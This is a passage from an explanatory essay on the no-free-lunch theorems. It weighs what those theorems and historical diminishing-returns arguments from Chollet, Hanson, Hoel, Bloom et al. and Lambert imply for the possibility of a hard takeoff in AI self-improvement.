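| 0, 1, 0 | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | Yes | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | 11 | 11 |

Both orders take a total of 11 tries over the seven functions that contain a 1, an average of 11/7, or about 1.57. The other four orders give the same result. Whichever candidate comes first scores 1 in four of the seven functions. The second candidate scores 1 in two of the remaining three, and the last function takes a third try. The total is always 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 11.

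Now suppose we know that the scores never fall from *a* to *c*, perhaps because *a*, *b* and *c* are increasing doses of a drug and a larger dose never works less well. This leaves three functions that contain a 1. Searching from *c* finds a 1 on the first try in all three. Searching from *a* takes 3, 2 and 1 tries, an average of 2, so searching from *c* is now twice as fast on average.

On the four functions we ruled out, searching from *c* takes 8 tries in total and searching from *a* takes 5. Starting from *c* therefore loses three tries on these functions, exactly as many as it saves on the functions that never fall. This is the sense in which there is no free lunch. But if the scores really never fall, these four functions never occur, so starting from *c* keeps its advantage.

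The total gains and losses must be equal, but the number of wins and losses can differ. The order *b*, *c*, *a* beats *a*, *b*, *c* on three functions, by one try each, and loses on two, by one try and by two. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid the worst defeats could therefore have a reason to prefer *a*, *b*, *c*, which never loses by more than one try, even though the averages are the same. Wolpert and Macready call such differences "head-to-head minimax distinctions" and say that little is known about how common they are.

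### The assumptions behind the search theorem

The most important assumption is that every possible objective function gets equal weight. With only ten on-off switches there are 1,024 candidates, and even if each scores only 0 or 1, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions, a number with 309 digits. In nearly all of them the scores look like random noise, so a candidate's score has nothing to do with the scores of similar candidates. According to *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019), a fundamental objection to the theorem is that many of the functions in the average would never arise in a real problem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make a sharper criticism of the learning theorem, arguing that its uniform average can be seen as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible, in which case it is no surprise that no algorithm learns.

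The theorem also measures effort only by the number of candidates tried. Wolpert and Macready exclude measures such as running time, so an algorithm that chooses each candidate in a millisecond ties with one that takes a year to make the same choice. If a programmer halves the computing power needed for the same search, algorithmic efficiency doubles, but performance by the theorem's measure stays the same. The theorem also leaves out methods that use knowledge of a problem's structure. If you know that the score is −(*x* − 3)², for instance, you can see that the best choice is *x* = 3 without trying any candidates. Wolpert and Macready give the example of branch and bound, which discards whole groups of candidates after working out from the problem's structure that none of them can be the best.

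The theorem also assumes that algorithms never try the same candidate twice. Many real algorithms do, including common versions of evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of candidates by mutation and selection, so Wolpert and Macready count only distinct tries. If we count every try, some algorithms are worse than others even in the uniform average. In the eight-function example, an algorithm that picks at random and forgets what it has tried needs about 2.07 tries on average, compared with 1.57 for any algorithm that remembers. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) confirms that algorithms which revisit candidates break the conditions of the theorem. Keeping a list of past tries therefore helps on some problems and never increases the number of tries on any, but an algorithm can make this improvement only once.

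Finally, the search space and the set of values have to be finite. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) shows that when the candidates are all the real numbers, no such theorem holds except in a few extreme cases. The finiteness requirement probably excludes few searches in practice. As Wolpert and Macready point out, a digital computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, usually 32 or 64, so any search it carries out is over a finite set.

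### Which sets of problems produce a tie

The original theorem covers the set of all possible functions. In the example, the algorithms also tied on the seven functions that contain a 1, but not on the functions that never fall. In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley worked out exactly which sets produce a tie, a result known as the sharpened no-free-lunch theorem.

The condition is that the set is closed under permutation. Permuting a function shuffles its scores among the candidates. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, define a set *F* as closed under permutation if, for every function *f* in *F* and every permutation π of the search space, the shuffled function *f*(π(*x*)) is also in *F*. By the sharpened theorem, all algorithms perform equally on average over *F*, on every measure of performance, if and only if *F* is closed under permutation.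 The average gives every function in *F* the same weight.

The three functions with exactly one 1, (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), form a closed set. Shuffling the values of any of them gives one of the three, and every order of search takes an average of 2 tries to find the 1. The functions that never fall do not form a closed set, because shuffling (0, 0, 1) can give (1, 0, 0), which falls. Every closed set consists of one or more groups, each containing every arrangement of a fixed collection of scores. Only 15 of the 255 non-empty subsets of the eight functions are closed, and the share is far smaller in larger search spaces.

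Closure leads to a tie even if we tell the algorithm exactly how many of the untried candidates have each score. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) explains that in a closed set, every arrangement of the remaining scores is equally likely. The next score therefore has the same probabilities whichever candidate the algorithm picks.

For the other direction, we need to show that if a set is not closed, some measure separates two algorithms. Take the set of functions that never fall, for example, where we give an algorithm one point if its three scores, in the order it finds them, are 0, 0, 1, and no points otherwise. The order *a*, *b*, *c* gets its point on the function (0, 0, 1), which is in the set. The order *c*, *b*, *a* could get a point only on (1, 0, 0), which is not in the set, so it gets none. We can build a pair of algorithms and a measure like this whenever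 a set contains a function but not every shuffled version of it. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, extend the theorem to functions with unequal probabilities.

This direction of the theorem guarantees only that some two algorithms differ on some measure, which may not be one anyone cares about. For example, the set that contains only (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) is not closed, but the orders *a*, *b*, *c* and *c*, *b*, *a* both take 1.5 tries on average to find a 1. So showing that real problems don't form a closed set would remove the guarantee of a tie, but it wouldn't show that any algorithm is much better than another.

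Igel and Toussaint also give a formula for how long a search takes when all algorithms tie. If *k* of the *n* candidates are good enough, every algorithm needs (*n* + 1)/(*k* + 1) tries to find one, averaged over all the ways of placing them. With a million candidates, that is about 500,000 tries if only one is good enough and about 999 if 1,000 are. Blind search can therefore work quite well when good answers are common, but becomes hopeless when they are rare.

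### What the theorems do not claim

The theorems allow for some algorithms being better than others on the problems people actually have. They would rule this out only if those problems were spread evenly over all possible functions or had a similar symmetry, and the theorems provide no evidence of that. Wolpert and Macready wrote in 1997 that the problems practitioners face are certainly not evenly distributed. Their example of successful research is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, and for which years of work have produced algorithms that suit the versions researchers care about. In 2020 Wolpert wrote that the theorems should "in no sense" be taken as advocating a uniform distribution, which is only a tool for comparing algorithms.

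The real world has structure, but Wolpert and Macready argue that the existence of structure does not by itself justify choosing any particular algorithm. The algorithm has to reflect the structure, which requires someone to know what it is or be lucky. In the eight-function example, knowing that the scores follow some pattern would not tell you where to start, because the pattern could be that they never rise, and then *a* would be the best place. Wolpert (2020) generalizes the point by averaging over all possible distributions of problems, instead of over the problems themselves, and finds that the algorithms tie again. These theorems leave open whether the real world's structure is of a kind that a general algorithm can use.

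Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore reject the slogan that all learning algorithms are equivalent. They think the lesson is that no rule for making predictions from data works everywhere, so each one needs an inductive bias, meaning assumptions that favor some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. They add that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a set of patterns to choose from. Learning theory can then show that a method such as cross-validation does well relative to the set it is given, and that anti-cross-validation does not. This is a good answer to the claim that standard methods have no justification, but someone still has to choose the set of patterns.

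Some other results called "no free lunch" do not average over problems. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, quotes a textbook theorem that every learner fails on some task on which another learner succeeds. This result holds even if real problems are not evenly distributed. But it is a much weaker claim, because a learner could fail on one strange task and still be the best at everything people want to do.

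Belot also quotes an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam about machines that predict the next digit in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. A machine succeeds if it gets every digit right from some point on. For any such machine *T*, we can write a program that computes each of *T*'s predictions and outputs the other digit, so *T* gets every digit of this sequence wrong. We can then build a second machine that predicts the digits of this sequence, but switches to copying *T* as soon as a digit doesn't match. The second machine succeeds on every sequence that *T* can learn, and also on this one, which *T* can't. Any mistake it makes before switching doesn't matter, because it only has to be right from some point on. By this standard, every learning machine can be improved on, so none is the best.

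## The case that the theorems rule out runaway self-improvement

The best-known attempt to use these theorems against a hard takeoff is *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, a 2017 essay by François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras. Part of the essay uses the history of science to argue that returns diminish. Its broadest argument starts from the theorem that no algorithm beats random chance across all possible problems. In a passage that MIRI quotes, Chollet concluded that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". On this view, an algorithm can only be good at problems of a particular kind.

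Chollet thought experience supports this. The AI systems of 2017 each did one narrow thing, such as playing Go or sorting images into categories. Humans and octopuses are likewise each good at being what they are. Chollet doubted that a newborn human's brain would last more than a few days in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea, because the brain has built-in expectations of hands that grab and a mouth that sucks.

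This would undermine the case for a hard takeoff because the usual argument depends on a single quantity, the *I* in Bostrom's formula, that speeds up its own growth. If intelligence is a bundle of separate skills, and improving one makes others worse, there is no such quantity. The theorem also covers programs that modify themselves. Even if a program rewrites its search rule after every try, the program as a whole is still a rule that picks what to try next based on the results so far. It therefore finds good answers no sooner than a program that never changes, when averaged over all possible problems.

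That last statement is correct. What it implies for AI is less clear, because people use it to support claims of very different strength:

- General intelligence cannot exist.
- General intelligence can exist, but an AI pays for every gain on one class of problems with a loss on another.
- An AI can get better at the problems that matter without losing anything important, but only if it gets information about those problems from somewhere.

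### Whether general intelligence can exist

If "general" means better than chance on average over every possible problem, Chollet is right, and no machine will ever be general. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied that this has no useful implications for the limits of AI, and called the theorem a "trivial" statement that nothing beats brute-force search on random instances of a problem. Almost all possible problems are noise, and nobody expects an AI to predict noise. AISafety.info's *What are the "no free lunch" theorems?* adds that an AI only has to work in our universe, which is highly structured.

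If the argument ruled out general intelligence in machines, it would also rule it out in people, because a human brain is a physical system too, as Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* points out. Yet people can do far more than octopuses can, and have even walked on the Moon, where none of their ancestors had to survive. Yudkowsky argues that learning from experience still works there because the Moon has enough in common with the Earth.

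This reply shows that the theorem allows intelligence at least as broad as ours, but not that anything better is possible. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who asked why humans could not already have the maximum possible intelligence. Perhaps they do, but the theorem gives no reason to think so, since its assumptions have nothing to do with human brains.

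In December 2025 Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on deep learning, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS". He argued that humans only seem general to themselves, and that they are bad at chess because they don't have the memory to search through enough sequences of moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

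According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted the no-free-lunch theorem and agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he counted a system as general if it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he thought human brains and large AI models come close to that. He also found it amazing that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

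Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) replied on behalf of LeCun, a co-author, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They define universal intelligence as acting intelligently in every computable environment, and they argue that humans have neither this nor the general intelligence Hassabis describes. People have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and they feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest human chess player ever, plays badly compared with programs that are not particularly hard to write.

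LeCun's side seems to have the better argument about what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, at least for takeoff. A 1980s home computer could also compute anything computable with unlimited time and memory, but a hard takeoff depends on what AI can do within about a year.

But LeCun's side does not conclude that AI will stay near the human level. Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim for AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun cites the no-free-lunch theorems against completely general intelligence, but has "no question" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains.

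The two sides disagree about timing. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, from May 2026, Hassabis thinks artificial general intelligence is possible within five years, while LeCun says current AI isn't intelligent. But neither thinks the theorem stops machines from surpassing people.

Chollet could still say that a collection of superhuman skills is not a single quantity that can explode. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) also argues that reducing intelligence to a single number requires an arbitrary choice, but it still defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. The feedback loop does not require general intelligence, because a system specialized in AI research could build a better one.

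Chollet has since described intelligence differently. In a post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he calls it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, which matters less and less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. This may be a better argument against an explosion, but it depends on how close AI is to the bound, which we can't learn from the no-free-lunch theorems.

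### Whether every gain has a price

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel also argued in 2017 that superintelligence is impossible, but he did not rely directly on the theorems, because they give weight to every possible problem, however unlikely. In *Superintelligence is a free lunch*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he instead proposes a looser "No Free Lunch principle" that applies to evolution and engineering as well as learning.

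Hoel argues that no organism could be fitter in every environment than the fittest creature already living there, though we can define such a superorganism. It would have to stand more heat than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, multiply faster than any bacterium and hunt better than a pack of orcas. But a change that suits an organism to one environment often, perhaps always, makes it less suited to others. Hoel likewise thinks that no single brain or neural network could play perfect Go, bluff at poker, factor immense numbers and instantly spot two matching pixels on a noisy screen, and that a generalist that did fairly well at everything would lose to specialists. As evidence from AI, Hoel cites work by Julian Togelius in which no game-playing program did well across a whole range of computer games.

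The superorganism is too demanding a standard, because a superintelligence would have to be much better than humans at many important things but wouldn't have to beat every specialist at everything. One reader replied to Hoel that humans outdo lizards at a huge variety of problems. There may be a boundary at which getting better at one thing always means getting worse at another, but humans could be far from it. The reader compared this boundary to the speed of light, which limits every machine but still lets machines go very fast.

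*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* gives reasons to think that humans are well inside the boundary. A human brain has to save energy, get rid of heat and fit through a birth canal, and evolution shaped it for getting along in groups as well as for solving problems. An AI could do without many abilities that only an animal needs. The post also points out that people who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at others, the reverse of what Hoel's principle suggests. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because good health or schooling could raise all of a person's abilities and hide a trade-off between the underlying algorithms.

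Hoel later added a note to the essay, granting that single systems now do very well across multiple tasks without switching between separate modules, and that human-equivalent general AI will probably arrive in Hoel's lifetime. Hoel still considers true superintelligence impossible. But the narrowness of AI systems was one of the essay's main pieces of evidence, and without it the case rests largely on the comparison with evolution.

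Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet accepts that generality has a price and asks how large it is. The example is Laplace's rule of succession, which predicts the flips of a coin that may be biased. The rule starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the next flip this probability of being heads:

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

Before any flips, this is 1/2. After four heads and no tails, it is 5/6.

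Three coin flips can produce eight sequences, and someone who always predicts 50 percent gives each of them a probability of 1/8. Laplace's rule gives three heads in a row a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, and the same for three tails. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the six mixed sequences share the remaining half and get 1/12 each. The rule therefore doubles the probability of the two sequences with the simplest pattern and lowers the probability of each of the others by a third.

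Over a longer sequence, the gains become enormous while the losses stay small. The table compares Laplace's rule with a specialist that always predicts a 73 percent chance of heads, over sequences of 100 flips. Each entry is the probability a rule gives to the whole sequence, divided by the probability given by always predicting 50 percent.

| Heads in 100 flips | Always predict 73 percent | Laplace's rule |
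|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1/145,000 | 1/8 |
| 73 | 59,000 | 6,500 |
| 7 | 1/(5 × 10²³) | 8 × 10¹⁷ |

The sequence with 50 heads stands for a world without patterns. Laplace's rule loses a factor of 8 on it, or about 2 percent per flip, and with 500 heads in 1,000 flips it loses only a factor of 25. If we only count right and wrong guesses, it loses nothing, because every guess about a fair coin is right half the time. The specialist beats Laplace's rule by a factor of 9 on the coin it was made for, but does terribly on the other two.

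Yudkowsky also uses the rule to answer the octopus example, showing that being specialised at birth doesn't stop a system from learning something else. Suppose a learner follows Laplace's rule but starts out as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. Its first prediction is 73 percent, the same as the specialist's. After 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time, its prediction has fallen to 13 percent, while the specialist's is still 73. The parts of the brain that control movement could be like either the learner or the specialist. Yudkowsky considers this an empirical question, and expects that people could in any case learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, as they learn to fly aeroplanes.

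Even broader rules can sacrifice little accuracy. Laplace's rule never detects that a coin is alternating between heads and tails. To fix this, we could bet 1 percent on perfect alternation and 99 percent on Laplace's rule. The new rule would soon predict each flip of an alternating coin with near certainty, and for any other coin it would lose the 1 percent only once. We could add a million such patterns with a one-in-a-million bet on each, and a correct pattern would make up for its long odds in about 20 flips, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million.

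But checking a million patterns takes computing power. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly argue that a system which divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. They expect an AI that folds both proteins and laundry to fold proteins less well than a specialist does, because tasks can compete for the same parts of a network. They call this an application of the no-free-lunch theorem, but their argument depends on limited resources, and the theorem counts only how many candidates an algorithm tries. They also acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, and that a large model can send each task to a specialised part of itself. These trade-offs are real, but their size depends on the tasks and the design, and more efficient algorithms would reduce them.

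### Where the information comes from

Laplace's rule does well because it predicts that the future will resemble the past, which is true in the table. If a run of heads made tails more likely, the rule could do worse than always predicting 50 percent, and a rule that predicted reversals would do well. As Wolpert and Macready argued, an algorithm has to suit the particular patterns it is applied to. Even Solomonoff induction, an extremely general rule that Yudkowsky also discusses, has an inductive bias, because it gives more weight to sequences that a short program can produce.

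The best version of the argument against runaway self-improvement rests on the need for a suitable bias. Suppose an AI writes a thousand new learning algorithms and wants to keep the best one. Its judgment of which is best reflects the assumptions it already has. It can test them, but the results will help only if later problems resemble the test problems. Repeatedly rewriting its own code gives the AI no new information about the world.

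But an AI can get this information from records people have made and by running experiments. For some problems the rules contain everything it needs, as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo Zero.

Wolpert and Macready's *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* showed that learning by self-play is an exception to the rule that all algorithms tie when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose a game gives you two possible moves and your opponent two possible replies. If each of the four outcomes can be a win or a loss, there are 16 possible games. You try each move once in practice, against the first reply, and then choose one for a match against an opponent who will always find the best reply. Choosing the move that did better in practice wins 6 of the 16 games, while choosing the one that did worse wins only 2. The first method does better even when all possible games count equally, because a loss in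 practice shows that a good opponent can beat that move.

How far an AI can get by improving its algorithms depends partly on how much information its current algorithms waste. When a coin alternates between heads and tails, Laplace's rule keeps putting the chance of heads at about 50 percent, while a person with the same data sees the pattern within a dozen flips. But if the flips are independent and the chance of heads is 73 percent, the only useful information in the data is the share of heads. An estimate from 12 flips is typically off by about 13 percentage points, and one from 200 flips by about 3. Getting the typical error down to one point takes about 2,000 flips, and a far more intelligent observer who started with no other information about the coin would need nearly as many.

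If AI research is mostly like the alternating coin, better algorithms could improve AI a great deal with existing data and chips. If it is mostly like the biased coin, even a brilliant AI researcher would spend much of its time waiting for results.

Of the three claims, only the need for information sets a general limit on self-improvement. General intelligence is impossible only in a sense that a hard takeoff doesn't require. Gains on some problems do mean losses on others, but much of the loss can fall on problems that never come up. The need for information doesn't rule out a hard takeoff either, but it could slow one down, depending on how much an AI can learn from what it already has and how quickly it can find out the rest.

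## The case that diminishing returns would hold the loop back

Many people who doubt that a hard takeoff will happen argue from the record of research rather than from the no-free-lunch theorems. So far, each advance has tended to take more effort than the last.

### Many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on this subject in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their blog posts. They disagreed most about the chance that a single AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the book, Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and Yudkowsky above 10 percent.

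Hanson asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that makes tools for making better tools. It keeps its main improvements to itself and plans to continue until it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build a set of tools that would improve one another. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools don't seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

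Hanson expected AI to be similar. If AI systems improve mainly by accumulating small, separate pieces that developers can share, the whole industry might advance very quickly, but no project would leave the others far behind. To pull that far ahead, a project would need a rapid series of deep insights into how to design the whole system. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would improve it about a millionfold, and he thought even that would be nowhere near enough. In the AI research he had looked at, he mostly saw variations on a few old ideas.

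Hanson also distrusted mathematical models of self-improvement. A model of two things that speed each other up can easily run to infinity if it leaves out everything else, including diminishing returns. A real economy contains many such loops, and together they usually produce steady exponential growth. By his count, the growth rate has jumped substantially only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry.

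Yudkowsky replied that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't race ahead of each other than that AIs as a group won't race ahead of humans. This is a serious gap in Hanson's case, because a hard takeoff does not require a single winner. A thousand competing projects that shared every discovery could still leave society with less than a year to respond. Engelbart's failure is evidence about whether one team can get ahead of the rest, but has little bearing on how fast all the teams could advance.

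Yudkowsky also argued that past growth rates are a poor guide. Writing and science changed how people use their brains, but the brain has kept the same basic structure since farming began. An AI that redesigned itself would change the thing that does the research. Hanson answered that economists had tested their models of innovation in many situations over decades, while Yudkowsky's theory rested on a handful of events, most of them in the distant past. But economists tested those models only on economies run by humans. Nobody has data on an economy whose workers can redesign themselves, so we have to either apply a tested model outside its range or use an untested one.

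When Yudkowsky later cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence that AI progress comes in large jumps, Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that one big earthquake shouldn't much change your estimate of how often big earthquakes happen. Two big jumps in a row would be stronger evidence. He also proposed testing the claim with citation data. The share of citations that goes to the most-cited papers is very similar across research fields, so if machine learning advanced in unusually large jumps, its top papers should have an unusually large share. Hanson expected no such difference. He acknowledged that citations might reflect only how an advance ranks within its field, in which case the test would not detect even very large jumps.

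### The complexity brake

Mark Greaves and Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen made a different argument in their 2011 article "The Singularity Isn't Near", a response to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected superhuman AI by 2045. *Existential risk from AI* quotes the central passage, which describes a "complexity brake". As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and must extend their theories in increasingly complicated ways. Allen and Greaves thought that writing the software for a singularity would require a deep scientific understanding of human cognition, and that the brake would slow progress towards that understanding.

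AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out Allen's argument step by step and objects that its claims about the pace of progress have too little support. To assess those claims, we would need comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI. Some people cite the number of patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. But this is weak evidence, because a patent count doesn't measure how much each invention matters.

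Developers have since built language models that do a great deal of valuable knowledge work, and they did so without first working out how the brain thinks. So the brake did not hold AI back in the way Allen and Greaves expected. It could still slow later improvements if each new model is more complicated than the last and therefore harder to improve.

Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's reply to Chollet that growing knowledge slows humans down for reasons that need not apply to machines. No human brain can hold it all, and every new person has to start learning from scratch. Copying skills from one AI to another would remove the need to train new specialists, but it would not make it easier to improve a system in which changing one part disrupts the others.

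### Science as a system that improves itself

In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), Chollet argues that science already improves itself, since each discovery gives scientists better theories and tools for making the next. If such feedback were enough to cause an explosion, science should have exploded long ago. Instead, he writes, it has advanced at a roughly constant pace despite exponentially growing effort. The number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900, then grew about tenfold per 50 years in the twentieth century. Yet in his judgement, physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before.

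He explained this with a toy model. A field contains 100 possible discoveries, and each has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, each with 100 points of effort, and each picks the remaining discoveries that give the greatest total impact. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher achieves an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246.

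In the model, the first two researchers together achieve 1.39 times as much as the first alone, and the first three achieve 1.69 times as much. These ratios are close to the square roots of 2 and 3, which doesn't fit the exponential decline Chollet described. If the pattern continues, four times the effort takes a field twice as far, so if effort grows exponentially, progress does too, at half the rate, at least until most of the discoveries have been made. The model's diminishing returns are too mild to explain linear progress.

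He then imagined an AI that uses each discovery to speed up its search for the next, while the impact of each discovery falls by a fixed factor. The AI's total knowledge approaches a ceiling, like the machines that never reach a score of 120, and its progress slows towards zero unless someone gives it exponentially more computing power. That conclusion depends on the impact falling by a fixed factor. Under the square-root pattern, an AI that knew twice as much would need twice the effort for its next gain, but if its speed were proportional to its knowledge, it would also work twice as fast, so its progress would be steady.

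In the AI Podcast Clips interview *François Chollet*, Chollet grants that recursive self-improvement is real and can speed up problem-solving. He doubts that it leads to an explosion, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. Yudkowsky agrees that recent science looks roughly linear, but he blames bureaucracy. He adds that world economic output has grown exponentially over almost any period, which means people have kept finding ways around whatever was in short supply.

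### Eighteen times as many researchers

There is no agreed unit for progress in physics, so it is hard to check Chollet's claim. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, used cases where progress has a number attached. They treat growth as the product of two terms:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

If the number of researchers rises and growth stays the same, each researcher must be contributing less. Bloom and colleagues found declining productivity across a range of industries, products and firms. Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the annual decline in productivity as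 about 6.8 percent, so productivity halves roughly every ten years. The blog Nintil points to a 2020 follow-up that extended the work beyond the United States.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that exponential growth is a strange baseline. After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as they were, and one more doubling would add as much density as all the earlier ones combined, so the need for more people is hardly surprising. If output is measured by density added rather than percentage growth, a chip researcher today achieves over a million times as much as one in the early 1970s.

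A feedback loop can accelerate if improvements come fast enough to make up for the growing difficulty. The number of chip researchers grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while chip density doubled more than twenty times. That gives an *r* of roughly five, well above the dividing line of 1. So ideas can get much harder to find while returns stay high enough for acceleration. This doesn't mean that chips could have improved themselves explosively, since each new generation also needed new factories. The figure for AI software could be very different, but Forethought makes the same comparison for AI and finds that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown.

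### What happens when the researchers improve

The historical evidence from Chollet and from Bloom and colleagues is also limited because it covers only growing numbers of people with the same kind of brain. As Yudkowsky points out, humans never used the gains from farming, science or computers to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons. Steady progress under growing human effort therefore doesn't show how fast progress would be if the researchers themselves kept getting better.

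Chollet answers that researchers have improved, because most of our problem-solving ability lies in our tools and culture rather than our brains. Computers became about a million times faster between 1960 and 2012, but he estimates that the stock of good algorithms became only a few times better. He thinks brains have never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI.

Yudkowsky finds that startling. He guesses that running AI researchers' brains a thousand times faster, with no new physics or biology experiments, would speed up AI research perhaps 50-fold, enough to fit a decade of research into about ten weeks. Making their computers a thousand times faster would speed it up by at most a factor of five. The disagreement is over whether human thought has been the main bottleneck. If it has, that would explain why faster computers brought only modest gains, and faster thinkers could bring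 much larger ones. But if there is always another bottleneck close behind, faster thinkers would bring only modest gains too.

### Friction inside an AI laboratory

Drawing on how laboratories build language models, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert argues in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026) that AI systems are already improving AI, but that friction will keep progress closer to a straight line than an exponential. He calls the process "lossy" because a growing share of the effort goes to waste as laboratories add agents and computing power.

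One source of friction is that AI agents are best at improving a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text. Users may not find a model with a lower error any more useful. Lambert says over 90 percent of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1 to 3 percent of performance without making the model worse at other things. The best researchers get many ideas to work together, which he considers a very different skill from improving a single number. He remembers similar excitement about automated machine learning during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, and says the technology never changed his job.

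Another source is the difficulty of dividing research among many agents. Lambert illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a fraction *p* of a job can be split among *n* workers and the rest has to be done in sequence, then:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

Suppose 90 percent of a research project can be split among agents working in parallel. Ten agents would finish the project 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred would finish it 9.2 times as fast, and even 10,000 would finish it less than ten times as fast. Lambert adds that copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas, and that few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for agents every day. Salvaggio similarly argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that a loop needs varied input and that agents with the same training tend to converge.

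Amdahl's law limits what more workers can do, but it assumes that the remaining 10 percent always takes the same time. Agents that think faster or have better ideas could shorten that part too. Yudkowsky cites a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people, who coordinated online and were led by four chess masters. The game suggests that Lambert is right that adding more minds of the same kind helps little, but also that one better mind can outperform a large group.

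The shortage of people to assign tasks would matter less if AI could choose its own research problems, as the argument for a software explosion assumes. Lambert expects the models to run into the same difficulty soon enough. He also thinks people will keep control of the largest budgets, because a company is unlikely to let AI systems use billions of dollars' worth of computing power for their own experiments. He doesn't consider this control a large source of friction, and it depends on what companies choose to do.

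### What the sceptics concede

Lambert expects a year or more of rapid progress. He says AI is already automating engineering, will go on to automate basic research on models, and could soon be able to replace most remote workers. But he doubts that it will find the new paradigms needed for a takeoff.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, also accepts that AI is helping to improve itself, but calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress far faster than nearly any other technology, and admits that he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

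Hanson concedes the most. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as saying that the world economy is likely to go through a transition in the next few centuries, after which it may double every few months or faster, instead of every fifteen years. He expects the transition to take roughly a decade, which would give people much longer to respond than a hard takeoff would. But an economy that doubled every three months would grow sixteenfold every year.

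## Whether the real world has structure that a general algorithm can use

The no-free-lunch theorems do not show whether real problems have structure in common. If they do, an algorithm that suits this structure can outperform others on nearly all the problems anyone cares about, and the theorems do not rule out an AI that keeps finding better algorithms.

### How rare an exact tie is

In search, all algorithms tie exactly when the set of problems is closed under permutation, meaning that it contains every shuffled version of each function in it. Igel and Toussaint counted these sets, each of which consists of whole groups of functions with the same collection of scores. With *n* candidates and *v* possible scores, the number of groups is:

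*g* = (*n* + *v* − 1)! / (*n*! × (*v* − 1)!)

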